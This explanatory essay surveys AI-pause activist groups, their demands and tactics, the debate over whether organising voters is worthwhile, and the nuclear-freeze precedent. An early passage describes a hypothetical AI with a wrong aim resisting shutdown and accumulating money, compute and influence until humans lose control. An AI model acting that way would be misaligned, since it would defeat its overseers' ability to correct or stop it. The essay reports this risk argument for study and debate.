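# Building a Civic Movement Against Existential Risk from AI: Arguments and Evidence on Grassroots Organising

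## What a civic movement on AI risk is and who is building one

A civic movement is a body of citizens who organise over years, in groups with members and leaders, to press a shared public demand. Since 2023, activists have started several such groups to restrain the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Some want to prevent an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Others began with concerns about jobs, data centres or the power of a few technology companies, and now often march alongside people who fear extinction. The most common demand is a pause in training more capable general-purpose AI, usually through a verified international treaty.

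### Why some researchers fear extinction

The worry is mostly about superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (October 2025) defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Developers train AI systems on data and feedback rather than writing in their aims line by line, and they have no reliable way to inspect the aims a system ends up with. A sufficiently skilled system with a wrong aim would have reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather money, computing power and influence, because these help with nearly any aim. Humanity could then lose control permanently and die out as a side effect of what the system was doing. Automating AI research makes the problem more urgent, since systems might improve faster than people can check them.

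People who take this risk seriously disagree about how likely it is. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun human understanding and control. Their statement does not mention extinction, and it asks the US government for tools to slow development rather than for a halt. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, in a post that campaigners reproduce on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page. The organisers of a planned march in Washington expect everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *March to Stop Superintelligence*).

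Many researchers reject the argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has called the fear preposterous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expected AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people and institutions keeping control of it.

### Constituencies, salience and organising

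Campaigners often talk about building a constituency, meaning a group of voters who may vote on an issue and whose concern is visible to politicians. Polls alone do not reveal one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, released a US poll in 2025 in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. These figures measure opinion but not salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Wiblin (2026) says in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already find the pace of AI dangerous and want more care taken, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". Legislators have no reason to act on voters' views about superintelligence if those voters choose candidates based on rent and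 hospitals.

Civic groups can mobilise supporters, which means getting them to take one action, or organise them, which means developing them into members who recruit and lead others. The political scientist Hahrie Han drew this distinction in a 2014 book on civic associations, and Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global, the central team of the international group PauseAI, rely on it in a 2026 appeal for funds. PauseAI does both. Its Activoice tool mobilises supporters by letting them send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. This is a form of grassroots lobbying, in which ordinary constituents contact their own representatives about a policy, usually with an organisation's help. PauseAI organises through its chapters, the national and local groups that run their own activities within the larger body. A chapter lead is supposed to teach other volunteers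 to do the work and then to lead others themselves.

A campaign can generate many emails with very little organisation behind it. At the American group Humans in Control, paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams, a design organisers call a "snowflake". The group sets itself the harder test of whether volunteers stay, take real responsibility and build teams that keep going without close staff direction. In the second half of 2026 it judged that it was too early to tell.

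Public campaigning of either sort differs from expert briefing, in which specialists explain a risk or a policy to officials and try to persuade them on the merits. Campaigning is meant to change how politically risky it is for an official to act. For most of its history the AI safety field preferred what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game": jobs in the laboratories, in government and at think tanks. The results of that approach included the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023, which the Trump administration later rescinded. Da Rui and Fournes think that large numbers of clumsy letters can still work, because briefers make the argument and the letters only have to show that voters care. They have an interest in this view, since letters are a large part of what PauseAI produces. In practice the same group may do both jobs, and PauseAI's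 German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

### What leaders notice: Tilly's four signals

The sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote a history of social movements since 1768, argued that movements get political leaders' attention by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

Worthiness means that participants look like people a leader should take seriously. Tilly's examples included sober dress and the presence of clergy. PauseAI's German chapter drew on academic standing by getting 152 professors to sign a public statement urging the government to support "red lines" for AI.

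Unity means that participants visibly want the same thing. The American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and PauseAI all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), though signing a joint declaration is easier than campaigning together.

Numbers are how many people turn up, sign or write. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past AI company offices in London. PauseAI UK described the march as the largest protest up to then devoted exclusively to the risks of AI, though it was small compared with protests for almost any other cause.

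Some participants are committed enough to accept personal hardship. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He had decided after a brief PauseAI protest that companies could ignore protests that were so easy to hold.

A group can make up for weakness in one signal with strength in another, but strengthening one can also weaken another. A hunger strike shows commitment but may make the group seem less worthy to a cautious legislator. A broad coalition adds numbers but strains unity, a problem this movement has had from early on.

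### From one protest to a crowded field

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. That November, members demonstrated outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and by May 2024 the group could coordinate protests across thirteen countries.

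PauseAI US registered in California in January 2024 as a separate entity from PauseAI because, it told donors, it lobbies and has to follow US lobbying law closely. Under its director, Holly Elmore, it has since moved away from its parent in style as well. In 2026 PauseAI told supporters that it no longer endorsed the American group's leadership, because attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to nonviolence. Commenters on the LessWrong thread *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* were divided. Several found it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence. One volunteer recalled hesitating to join PauseAI UK because they believed the whole organisation supported Elmore's approach. Elmore holds that working for the AI companies is wrong and that there is no right way to say so that they will want to hear. The two groups' names are still nearly identical,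 so a newcomer could easily confuse them.

Stop AI formed in 2024 as a more radical group than PauseAI. Some of its members have been arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Wikipedia's article *Stop AI*. ControlAI, which is less radical than PauseAI, began as a think tank. When Ben and Severin surveyed the field in 2025, it had spoken to 70 British parliamentarians, 31 of whom agreed to oppose superintelligence publicly.

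Several new organisations appeared in 2026. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as director in August. Pull the Plug, a new British group, helped to organise the February march in London. Trazzi's Stop the AI Race marched on laboratories in San Francisco in March and July. Irreplaceable launched in August, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. Several AI researchers issued public warnings in September, and by October Irreplaceable was running a national walkout.

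### Who wants what in late 2026

The groups' own pages are the best guide to their demands, because press accounts tend to oversimplify them. Futurism described the March protest in San Francisco as a call for "a complete stop to AI development". On its event page, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked for a narrower, conditional global pause. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined in July, gives the full wording in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). The demand is that each major laboratory's chief executive commit to pausing if every other major laboratory credibly does the same.

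The other demands come from Stop AI's published proposal, PauseAI US's mission statement, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page, Pull The Plug's *About Us* page, and the PauseAI, Humans in Control and Irreplaceable material already mentioned. In the table, "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, which Stop AI uses to mean AI smarter than humans. A 501(c)(3) is a US charity that can do only limited lobbying, while a 501(c)(4) can do more political work.

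| Group | Country | Form | Demand | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Founded in the Netherlands; more than 15 national groups | Federation of volunteer chapters with a small paid centre | Pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty | Extinction and other catastrophe |
| PauseAI US | United States | 501(c)(3); grassroots lobbying and rallies | Pause on frontier AI until it is safe to proceed | Extinction |
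| Stop AI | United States | Non-violent civil resistance | Permanent government ban on AGI | Extinction, with mass job loss |
| Stop the AI Race | United States | Marches on company offices | Every major laboratory's chief executive commits to a conditional pause | Extinction |
| ControlAI | Britain; also active in the US, Canada and Germany | Briefs lawmakers; helps the public write to them | Prohibition of superintelligence | Extinction |
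| Humans in Control | United States | Joint 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4); volunteer teams | Verifiable international agreement not to build AI that humans cannot control | Loss of control alongside present harms |
| Irreplaceable | United States | Non-profit working with partner groups; walkouts | "Freeze AI Now", with federal regulation | Jobs, climate, surveillance; also cites extinction |
| Pull the Plug | Britain | Non-violent grassroots group | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI, funded by the government | Democratic control, work, environment |

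The first five groups centre on extinction, but Pull the Plug does not. Its call for a London march on 5 December 2026, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage and does not mention extinction. Irreplaceable and Humans in Control fall in between. Irreplaceable opens with laboratory staff saying that AI might kill everyone, then turns to careers, backyards and privacy. Humans in Control lists employment, child safety and scams alongside catastrophic risk, and its long-term goal is an agreement on uncontrollable AI.

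These concerns lead to different definitions of success. Wage insurance or limits on automation could satisfy many people who fear for their jobs, even if companies kept training larger models. Under a verified pause on new training, companies could still replace workers with existing systems. Pull the Plug wants a citizens' assembly to decide, and that assembly could hear the experts and vote to continue AI development. A freeze enacted by Congress alone would not satisfy PauseAI, whose leaders don't consider a unilateral pause a long-term solution.

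Campaigners focused on AI's immediate harms and those focused on extinction protest together, despite their different priorities. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, found a small civil society response, concentrated in the Global North and divided between these two concerns. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug ran the February march together across that divide. PauseAI's leaders, who are not neutral witnesses, say that people who had come about present-day harms arrived at the pause demand "of their own accord" in the assembly afterwards. Irreplaceable lists Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race as partners in its walkout, along with nurses and climate campaigners. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, reports the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half of Stop the AI Race's participants come from AI safety circles and half from groups opposed to data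 centres.

The field's size is harder to judge than its aims because most of the published figures come from the groups themselves. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a roundup from November 2026, also takes most of its descriptions from the groups and warns that nobody has independently verified them. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. ControlAI says it has briefed over 400 lawmakers and that more than 125 British lawmakers support its campaign. PauseAI reports about 200 volunteer applications a month, but its French chapter, the first to support itself, has only a little over a hundred paying members. Crowds have also been modest. PauseAI US drew close to 100 people to the Capitol in April 2026, according to *A future worth fighting for* by its organiser De Simone. Irreplaceable's October walkout reached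 50 cities and campuses, and KQED counted about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's San Francisco office.

Team Human advertises that the creators involved in its *#TeamHuman* petition for a global slowdown, which the Center for AI Safety will deliver to lawmakers, have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Legislators can't tell how many of those subscribers live in their districts or would vote based on the issue.

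## Deciding whether a movement is worth building

Someone can believe that AI might cause extinction and still think that organising voters is a poor way to prevent it. Other work might do more good, and a clumsy movement might do harm. The fullest case in favour comes from da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, who wrote it to raise money for PauseAI. It has four premises:

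1. Legislators who accept the risk still don't act on it, because no voters will reward them for acting.
2. Organised voters would change that.
3. Very few people are doing the organising.
4. A movement can grow large enough before anyone builds superintelligence.

### The missing constituency

Da Rui and Fournes imagine an expert briefing a member of the European Parliament (MEP). The briefing is good, and the MEP mostly believes it. But acting would use up political capital and start a fight with an industry that her own government is courting, and she would look foolish if her more cautious colleagues turned out to be right. Her constituents write to her about other things, so she does nothing. If they had been writing to her about AI for six months, the expert's case would be no stronger, but she could agree with it at less political risk.

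The post's real example is Saskia Bricmont, an MEP who attended PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. This is thin evidence. The post describes the exchange twice, and in the stronger version the MEP "could not act" without public support, which is different from wanting more of it. Asking for public support can also be a polite way to promise nothing. At the same conference, Brando Benifei, who had co-led the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, suggested extending the EU's code of practice to restrict development beyond certain capability thresholds. No large constituency was demanding this, although a suggestion carries much less political risk than a vote.

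A visible movement would influence politicians through votes and also by making it safer for them to voice worries about AI. Many keep those worries private because being early and wrong hurts them more than being late and wrong along with everyone else. Fournes used to work in quantitative finance, where fund managers have a similar incentive because they lose their clients if they lose money alone, but not if everyone else loses money too.

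### Five conditions for a pause

Da Rui and Fournes think that an international pause needs five things:

1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and governance framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

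They say PauseAI can help supply the public mandate, the political will and the readiness for sudden events. They leave elite agreement and the framework mostly to experts and policy organisations. Their claim about the major powers looks the weakest, because PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation whose leadership it no longer endorses.

If a pause needs all five conditions, the value of a movement depends heavily on other people's work. A large constituency might win only a symbolic law if nobody has worked out how to verify a ban. Fournes partly avoids this problem by treating the pause as a rallying point. He argues that PauseAI is really building a constituency, which could also support red lines, verification or an international agency. That gives the movement more ways to be useful, but some of those measures would reduce the risk of extinction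 much less than a pause would.

### Moyer's four roles

Da Rui and Fournes explain where PauseAI fits using a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer. Moyer thought that a lasting movement needs people in four roles, and that it stalls when one role is unfilled or crowds out the others.

- **Citizens** understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Da Rui and Fournes put science communicators here, along with experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.
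- **Change agents** organise the citizens and win over the majority. PauseAI claims this role.
- **Reformers** work inside institutions by briefing politicians and drafting policy, as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do.
- **Rebels** force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. PauseAI also holds protests, but says that it does so to show how large and serious its constituency is.

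Da Rui and Fournes call the scheme a practitioner's heuristic. It is a convenient way to look for gaps, but it can't show which gap matters most. A group in any of the four roles could use it to argue for its own funding.

### Have legislators been persuaded at all?

The story of the convinced but idle MEP assumes that experts have already convinced policymakers. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers, doubts this in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026). The post estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. It sorts policymakers into four levels: aware that serious people are worried, convinced, actively engaged, and willing to push for safety even when doing so hurts their own interests. It places the forty members of the US Congress who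 had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control at one of the two lower levels. The author could find only about three policymakers at the top level.

That gap is compatible with either diagnosis. The other members may be convinced but see no reward in acting, or they may never have been convinced. ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026) supports the second explanation. It calls basic awareness of artificial superintelligence (ASI) the main bottleneck and reports that one in two of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed went on to support its campaign. But adding a name to a statement is easy for a legislator, whereas a binding treaty would mean giving up economic and military advantages. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer and the sharpest published critic of movement-building, also finds in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that AI safety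 advocates were good at informing receptive policymakers but poorly equipped for fights that required leverage. His agreement that some fights require leverage suggests that persuasion has limits, even if many legislators haven't yet heard the argument.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). A commenter from CeSIA, replying to da Rui and Fournes, pointed out that no visible constituency had asked for this and that it was hard to see what politicians gained by it. If a government can force a company to withdraw a frontier model without public pressure, voters may matter less than campaigners think.

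Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but argued that they won't agree to a lasting international pause without it, because a pause would hurt a powerful industry and what governments see as their own interest in staying ahead. He added that when an executive acts overnight without a constituency, another can reverse the decision just as quickly. The timing partly supports this, since the models were back on 1 July, less than three weeks later. His claim about a lasting pause is difficult to test because no such pause exists. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency, but argue that the incentives to continue are much stronger for AI.

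The same commenter suspected that anyone in the AI safety community with contacts in the White House has far more leverage than a movement does. Fournes agrees that influencing top officials achieves more when it works, but he thinks they are very hard to steer and that industry has already spent far more money and effort on them. Industry also had far more access in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory, which the CeSIA post cites, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. The post proposes briefing the advisers, staffers and journalists around a leader, which requires more briefers but not necessarily marches.

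This comparison is irrelevant to most volunteers because they have no such contacts. One director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, emails and meets politicians because nothing more useful comes to mind. But a donor choosing between a well-connected lobbyist and a chapter organiser does have to make the comparison.

### Organised voters or opinion polls

Some experimental evidence suggests that messages from constituents change votes. In *Writing your representatives*, Michael Dickens found two trials in which volunteers contacted randomly chosen state legislators about a bill. Support rose by 20 percentage points in New Hampshire, where each legislator got about three messages, and by 12 points in Michigan, where they typically got 22 phone calls. But each trial covered only one bill, and a few messages stand out more to state legislators, who hear from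 far fewer people than members of Congress do.

Polls take fewer resources than letters or chapters. The CeSIA commenter thought a good survey could already show legislators and candidates that the public is on side, although it would do less to move officials in government departments. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. It also reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers. If polls were enough, majorities this large should have produced something closer to a pause by now. Da Rui and Fournes think letters add evidence that voters gave up some of their time and may remember the issue at the next election, though an Activoice email takes very little time.

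Voters can also influence a decision without an AI safety movement behind them. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike out a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) credits genuine popular opposition, which the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn helped to channel, and says that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. The episode is evidence that visible public feeling changes votes and that safety campaigners don't have to create it. However, this campaign was to stop a proposal, while a treaty would need voters to stay interested through years of negotiation.

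### How neglected is the work?

Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, made an earlier case in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023). She argued that the AI safety field was already good at working within institutions but was overlooking a large opportunity to put pressure on them from outside, partly because its members knew little about advocacy.

Several later surveys of the field also found too little advocacy. Dickens, in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps* (2025), identified 77 relevant organisations and judged that policy advocacy and communication were neglected. The CeSIA post estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and that the whole governance field has roughly 500 people. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* bases the conclusion in its title on about 30 interviews, mainly in Britain. Transformer's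 *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that a broader base may be the field's only way to get what it wants. Some of these sources have an interest in finding that more advocacy is needed, since CeSIA does advocacy itself and BlueDot's interviewees included people from grassroots campaigns.

The gap has probably narrowed during 2026 as Humans in Control, Irreplaceable and other groups have appeared. Da Rui and Fournes write that only PauseAI is building this kind of infrastructure across continents, but the CeSIA commenter noted that ControlAI is doing so too. A shortage of people doing this work is a reason to join them only if the work is worth doing.

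A new movement can also crowd out better work by taking its money or staff. Da Rui and Fournes list this among their failure modes and admit that it is hard to observe, since nobody sees what the money would otherwise have bought. They propose watching whether their donations come from the same pool that funds other valuable work. The problem seems small for volunteers. One who left a software job to work unpaid for PauseAI full time said they could not have worked in AI safety otherwise. The problem is larger for experienced staff. In the comments, the PauseAI team asks competent people doing other things to check whether joining PauseAI would be a better use of their time, and some of those people must already be doing useful safety work.

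Dickens, a donor who weighed these questions, planned in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) to give $40,000 to PauseAI US even though he expected the push for a pause to fail. He calls the push "a bad plan", but less bad than the others he has heard of.

### Whether there is time

Da Rui and Fournes aim to reach critical mass within two to three years. Fournes puts the chance of building a large and effective movement in under two years above 80% if PauseAI's resources grow tenfold. Each organiser would train others, so that growth compounds.

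The record so far gives limited support to such a confident forecast. PauseAI's first protest in 2023 drew a handful of people, and its London march in 2026 drew about 300. But in a 2025 discussion of *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an organiser said that attendance at the San Francisco protests had stayed at about 25 to 40. Another participant, who had campaigned for internet freedom and against a railway station in Germany, remembered protests that were big from the start, and doubted that a movement that stays flat for many months is likely to take off. The organiser replied that large protests nearly always rest on earlier organising, even when they look spontaneous. Others in the thread pointed out that the German railway protests drew on decades of environmental campaigning. If so, flat attendance is a poor guide to what a group could do after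 a shocking event, and funders can't use it to tell which small groups are ready for one.

The fourth premise also depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Someone who expects it within a year or two has little reason to start chapters that need three years to mature, and should probably prefer briefing officials now. For someone who expects it later, the same chapters are much more worthwhile. Da Rui and Fournes stress urgency, but their own plan needs a few years to carry out.

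### Working outside the US and China

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, while PauseAI's chapters are mainly in Europe and Australia. One potential donor, commenting on da Rui and Fournes, guessed that a treaty is three times as likely to go through if it originates with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted to having no evidence for the number.

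A volunteer with PauseAI Australia answered that every country has some influence. Australia gets on well with the United States and trades heavily with China. Another volunteer suggested that a non-aligned country such as Indonesia or Singapore could propose terms that neither power would see as surrender. ControlAI plans to spend 60% of its advertising budget in the US, but it also believes that two or three highly motivated middle powers could do much to secure a ban. A commenter on ControlAI's plan called the matter "US-led or bust" and said that people on Capitol Hill mostly deride even the EU's AI Act.

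Legislators may be easier to reach in smaller countries, so a 3:1 penalty would not settle the question even if it were right. ControlAI's single staff member in Canada briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. In the US, one staff member, joined by a second near the end, met 18 members of Congress in five months. The Canadian rate was roughly four times the US rate, about enough to cancel the penalty. However, the US team also briefed more than 90 congressional offices, and if those briefings count as equivalent to meeting members, the Canadian advantage disappears.

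Some smaller countries may have a different kind of leverage. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes a second route to a pause, through the companies that make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Dutch or Taiwanese voters could therefore press their own governments over the supply of equipment or chips that AI companies depend on, while Australian voters would have to rely on diplomacy.

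### Polarisation and other ways to do harm

The objections so far imply that a movement might be a waste of money. Leicht thinks it would probably do more harm than good. He argues that politicians who receive 5,000 calls about AI treat the callers as a sample of the wider public mood, rather than as 5,000 votes to win. If they learn that funded organisations recruited the callers, they will stop trusting the sample, and may dismiss even people who would have called anyway. Leicht says senior officials in the Trump administration already disregard much of the input they can trace to major AI safety funders.

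Leicht expects expert groups to suffer too, because the public knows little about AI safety and will judge the whole field by its most visible protesters. Movements also find it difficult to change their demands. One built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Since nobody can see the risk of extinction go down, its members would struggle to agree on whether a change of course was working. Leicht also fears that causes with more popular appeal would co-opt the movement. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder to discredit, but their members would not be asking for a treaty on superintelligence.

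*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* supports telling the general public about the danger but calls PauseAI's protests premature. Drawing on research into persuasion, it argues that the first attempt to persuade someone is the most effective and that a failed attempt makes the next one harder. People who first hear of extinction risk from a fringe protest may therefore never be persuaded. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which has studied how to communicate the risk, agreed that activism won't achieve much until the public is informed, but thought groups like PauseAI are a net benefit because they help to inform it.

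The main reply to Leicht is that a public movement about AI will form whatever safety campaigners do. If PauseAI doesn't lead it, the CeSIA commenter expects another group to do so, perhaps over jobs or copyright. The head of CeSIA adds that AI policy is already partisan. These replies carry some weight, because Irreplaceable and Pull the Plug have since drawn crowds with a wide mix of complaints. They don't address the point about funding, though, which applies to some groups more than others. A chapter of unpaid volunteers who recruit their friends has a better claim to represent real public opinion than a mailing list built through paid advertising. Polarisation may also not be the most likely problem. In *The Flood* (2026), Leicht reports that heavy election spending by industry has led some candidates to avoid talking about AI altogether.

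Another critic, commenting on ControlAI's plan, worried that a successful campaign could do more harm than a failed one. They argued that early warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments might respond to the same warnings by racing to build AI weapons. ControlAI replied that an entrepreneur and a researcher had continued doing their usual jobs in those cases, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people and should be more cautious. The commenter was not persuaded, but concluded that campaigners need a mass movement strong enough to overrule elites. On this view, quietly briefing senior officials is more dangerous than building a movement.

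### Putting numbers on it

There are two published estimates of the value of this work. In *Writing your representatives*, Dickens multiplied the effect of one message on a legislator's vote by the number of legislators and by the chance that a small shift in votes would change the result. He adjusted for the larger population that Congress represents, and doubled the number of messages required because Congress attracts more attention than a state legislature. The model implies that 19,000 messages give a 1% chance of changing the outcome of one vote in Congress. If volunteers' time is given a dollar value, changing the outcome of a bill costs about $58 million in Congress and $3.1 million in California.

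PauseAI US reports 5,000 calls and emails. By this measure, they would have had about a 0.3% chance of changing one vote if they all concerned the same bill. ControlAI's supporters have sent over 200,000 messages, which would have had about a 10% chance on the same assumption. Dickens warns that the model only applies to campaigns of normal size, so sending two million letters would not guarantee that a law passes. His two trials also involved ordinary state bills, and a law that threatened the AI industry would meet much stronger opposition.

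ControlAI's estimate is more ambitious and has less evidence behind it. The organisation gave itself about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. Two of the plan's authors guessed independently and reached similar figures, but according to a footnote the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling". They had considered several barriers, including whether ControlAI could grow without losing its internal culture and whether AI could become one of the ten most salient issues in the US and two or three other major countries. Small changes in such guesses can change the overall estimate a great deal. Five independent barriers, each with a 63% chance of being overcome, give a 10% chance overall, while a 50% chance for each gives 3%. Critics asked why readers should trust the forecast without a record of earlier ones, and ControlAI changed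 the post's title.

A simple example shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that a donor gives a movement $3 million over three years, and make these assumptions, which are purely illustrative:

- The money has a 20% chance of producing a movement that legislators notice and that would not otherwise exist.
- Without that movement, the chance of an effective treaty is 10%.
- The movement has a 60% chance of raising this to 12%, a 20% chance of polarising the issue and lowering it to 8%, and a 20% chance of making no difference.
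- A treaty cuts the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points.

If the movement exists, the expected change in the chance of a treaty is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 percentage points. Multiplying by the 20% chance that the money creates the movement gives 0.16 points. Multiplying that by the 20-point cut in risk gives an expected cut of 0.032 points, or about 1 in 3,100. The table changes one assumption at a time.

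| Assumption changed | Range | Cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.032 |
| Chance that the money creates a noticeable movement | 5% to 80% | 0.008 to 0.128 |
| Cut in extinction risk from a treaty | 5 to 38 points | 0.008 to 0.061 |
| Size of the movement's effect on the chance of a treaty, up or down | 0.1 to 10 points | 0.002 to 0.160 |
| Chance of helping and chance of polarising | 20% and 60%, to 80% and 0% | −0.032 to 0.064 |

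The 38-point figure comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The CeSIA post quotes his estimate that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, and notes that he now estimates a smaller reduction.

The answer depends mostly on how much the movement changes the chance of a treaty. The plausible size of this effect varies a hundredfold, far more than anything else in the table, and it is the only assumption that can make the result negative. If polarising the issue lowered that chance by six points instead of two, the expected benefit would be exactly zero. Neither Dickens's trials nor ControlAI's briefings measure this effect, because no movement has yet observably changed the prospects of an AI treaty.

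Even a 1 in 3,100 cut in the risk of extinction (about 0.032 percentage points) is equivalent to saving about 2.6 million of the roughly eight billion people now alive, at little more than a dollar each. Almost any project with some chance of preventing extinction looks like a bargain by this measure, so it is more useful to compare the movement with other ways to spend the same $3 million on the same danger. If the money would otherwise have gone to safety work that cut the risk by 0.02 points, the movement reduces risk by 0.012 points more. If the donor instead applies only the 3:1 penalty for working outside the US, the movement's benefit falls to about 0.011 points. If both objections apply, the donor would have done better to fund the other work, because 0.011 points is less than 0.02.

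## Learning from earlier campaigns to halt a technology

No movement has yet changed the prospects of an AI treaty, so the nearest evidence comes from campaigns against other technologies. Two are especially useful because an AI treaty would have to overcome both military rivalry and commercial interests. Americans in the 1980s demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Europeans in the 1990s turned against genetically modified (GM) crops, from which several large companies expected to profit heavily.

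### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, spoke to a gathering of American peace activists. Several of their organisations wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Forsberg thought most Americans would join them if they asked both countries to stop together. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

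The nuclear freeze campaign began in small towns. In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings did the same. On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn, ten states with about a third of the US electorate held freeze referendums, and the freeze won in nine of them. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

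The nuclear freeze campaign found Congress harder to persuade. Cortright (2022) writes in *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race* that the organisers had planned to spend several years building support in congressional districts before asking for legislation. But sympathetic senators announced a resolution in March 1982, and the campaign had little choice but to go along. The version the House passed in May 1983 was non-binding and left the American and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the resolution. In 1984 Ronald Reagan easily won re-election against a Democrat who had endorsed the freeze, and the two countries never negotiated one.

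A parallel campaign that opposed only the MX missile did better. Over five years of lobbying, it helped cut the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50.

### Did the campaign move Reagan?

Before he became president, Reagan opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-based intermediate-range missiles. Historians disagree about how much the freeze campaign contributed to this.

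Wittner gives the nuclear freeze campaign a great deal of credit. In April 1982, shortly after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. In the autumn of 1983, with protests spreading, he startled his secretary of state, George Shultz, by suggesting that he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons if the pressure over arms control kept growing. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites memos from Reagan's presidential library that show White House staff followed the campaign closely. One staff member argued that the administration would have to adopt the language of a freeze to win over any of the movement.

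These memos are better evidence than memoirs because officials wrote them for each other at the time. They show that the campaign worried the White House and affected what Reagan said. They are much weaker evidence about policy, since politicians can borrow a movement's language to defeat it. Maar thinks this is roughly what happened in March 1983, when Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield. It offered frightened voters protection from nuclear war without a freeze.

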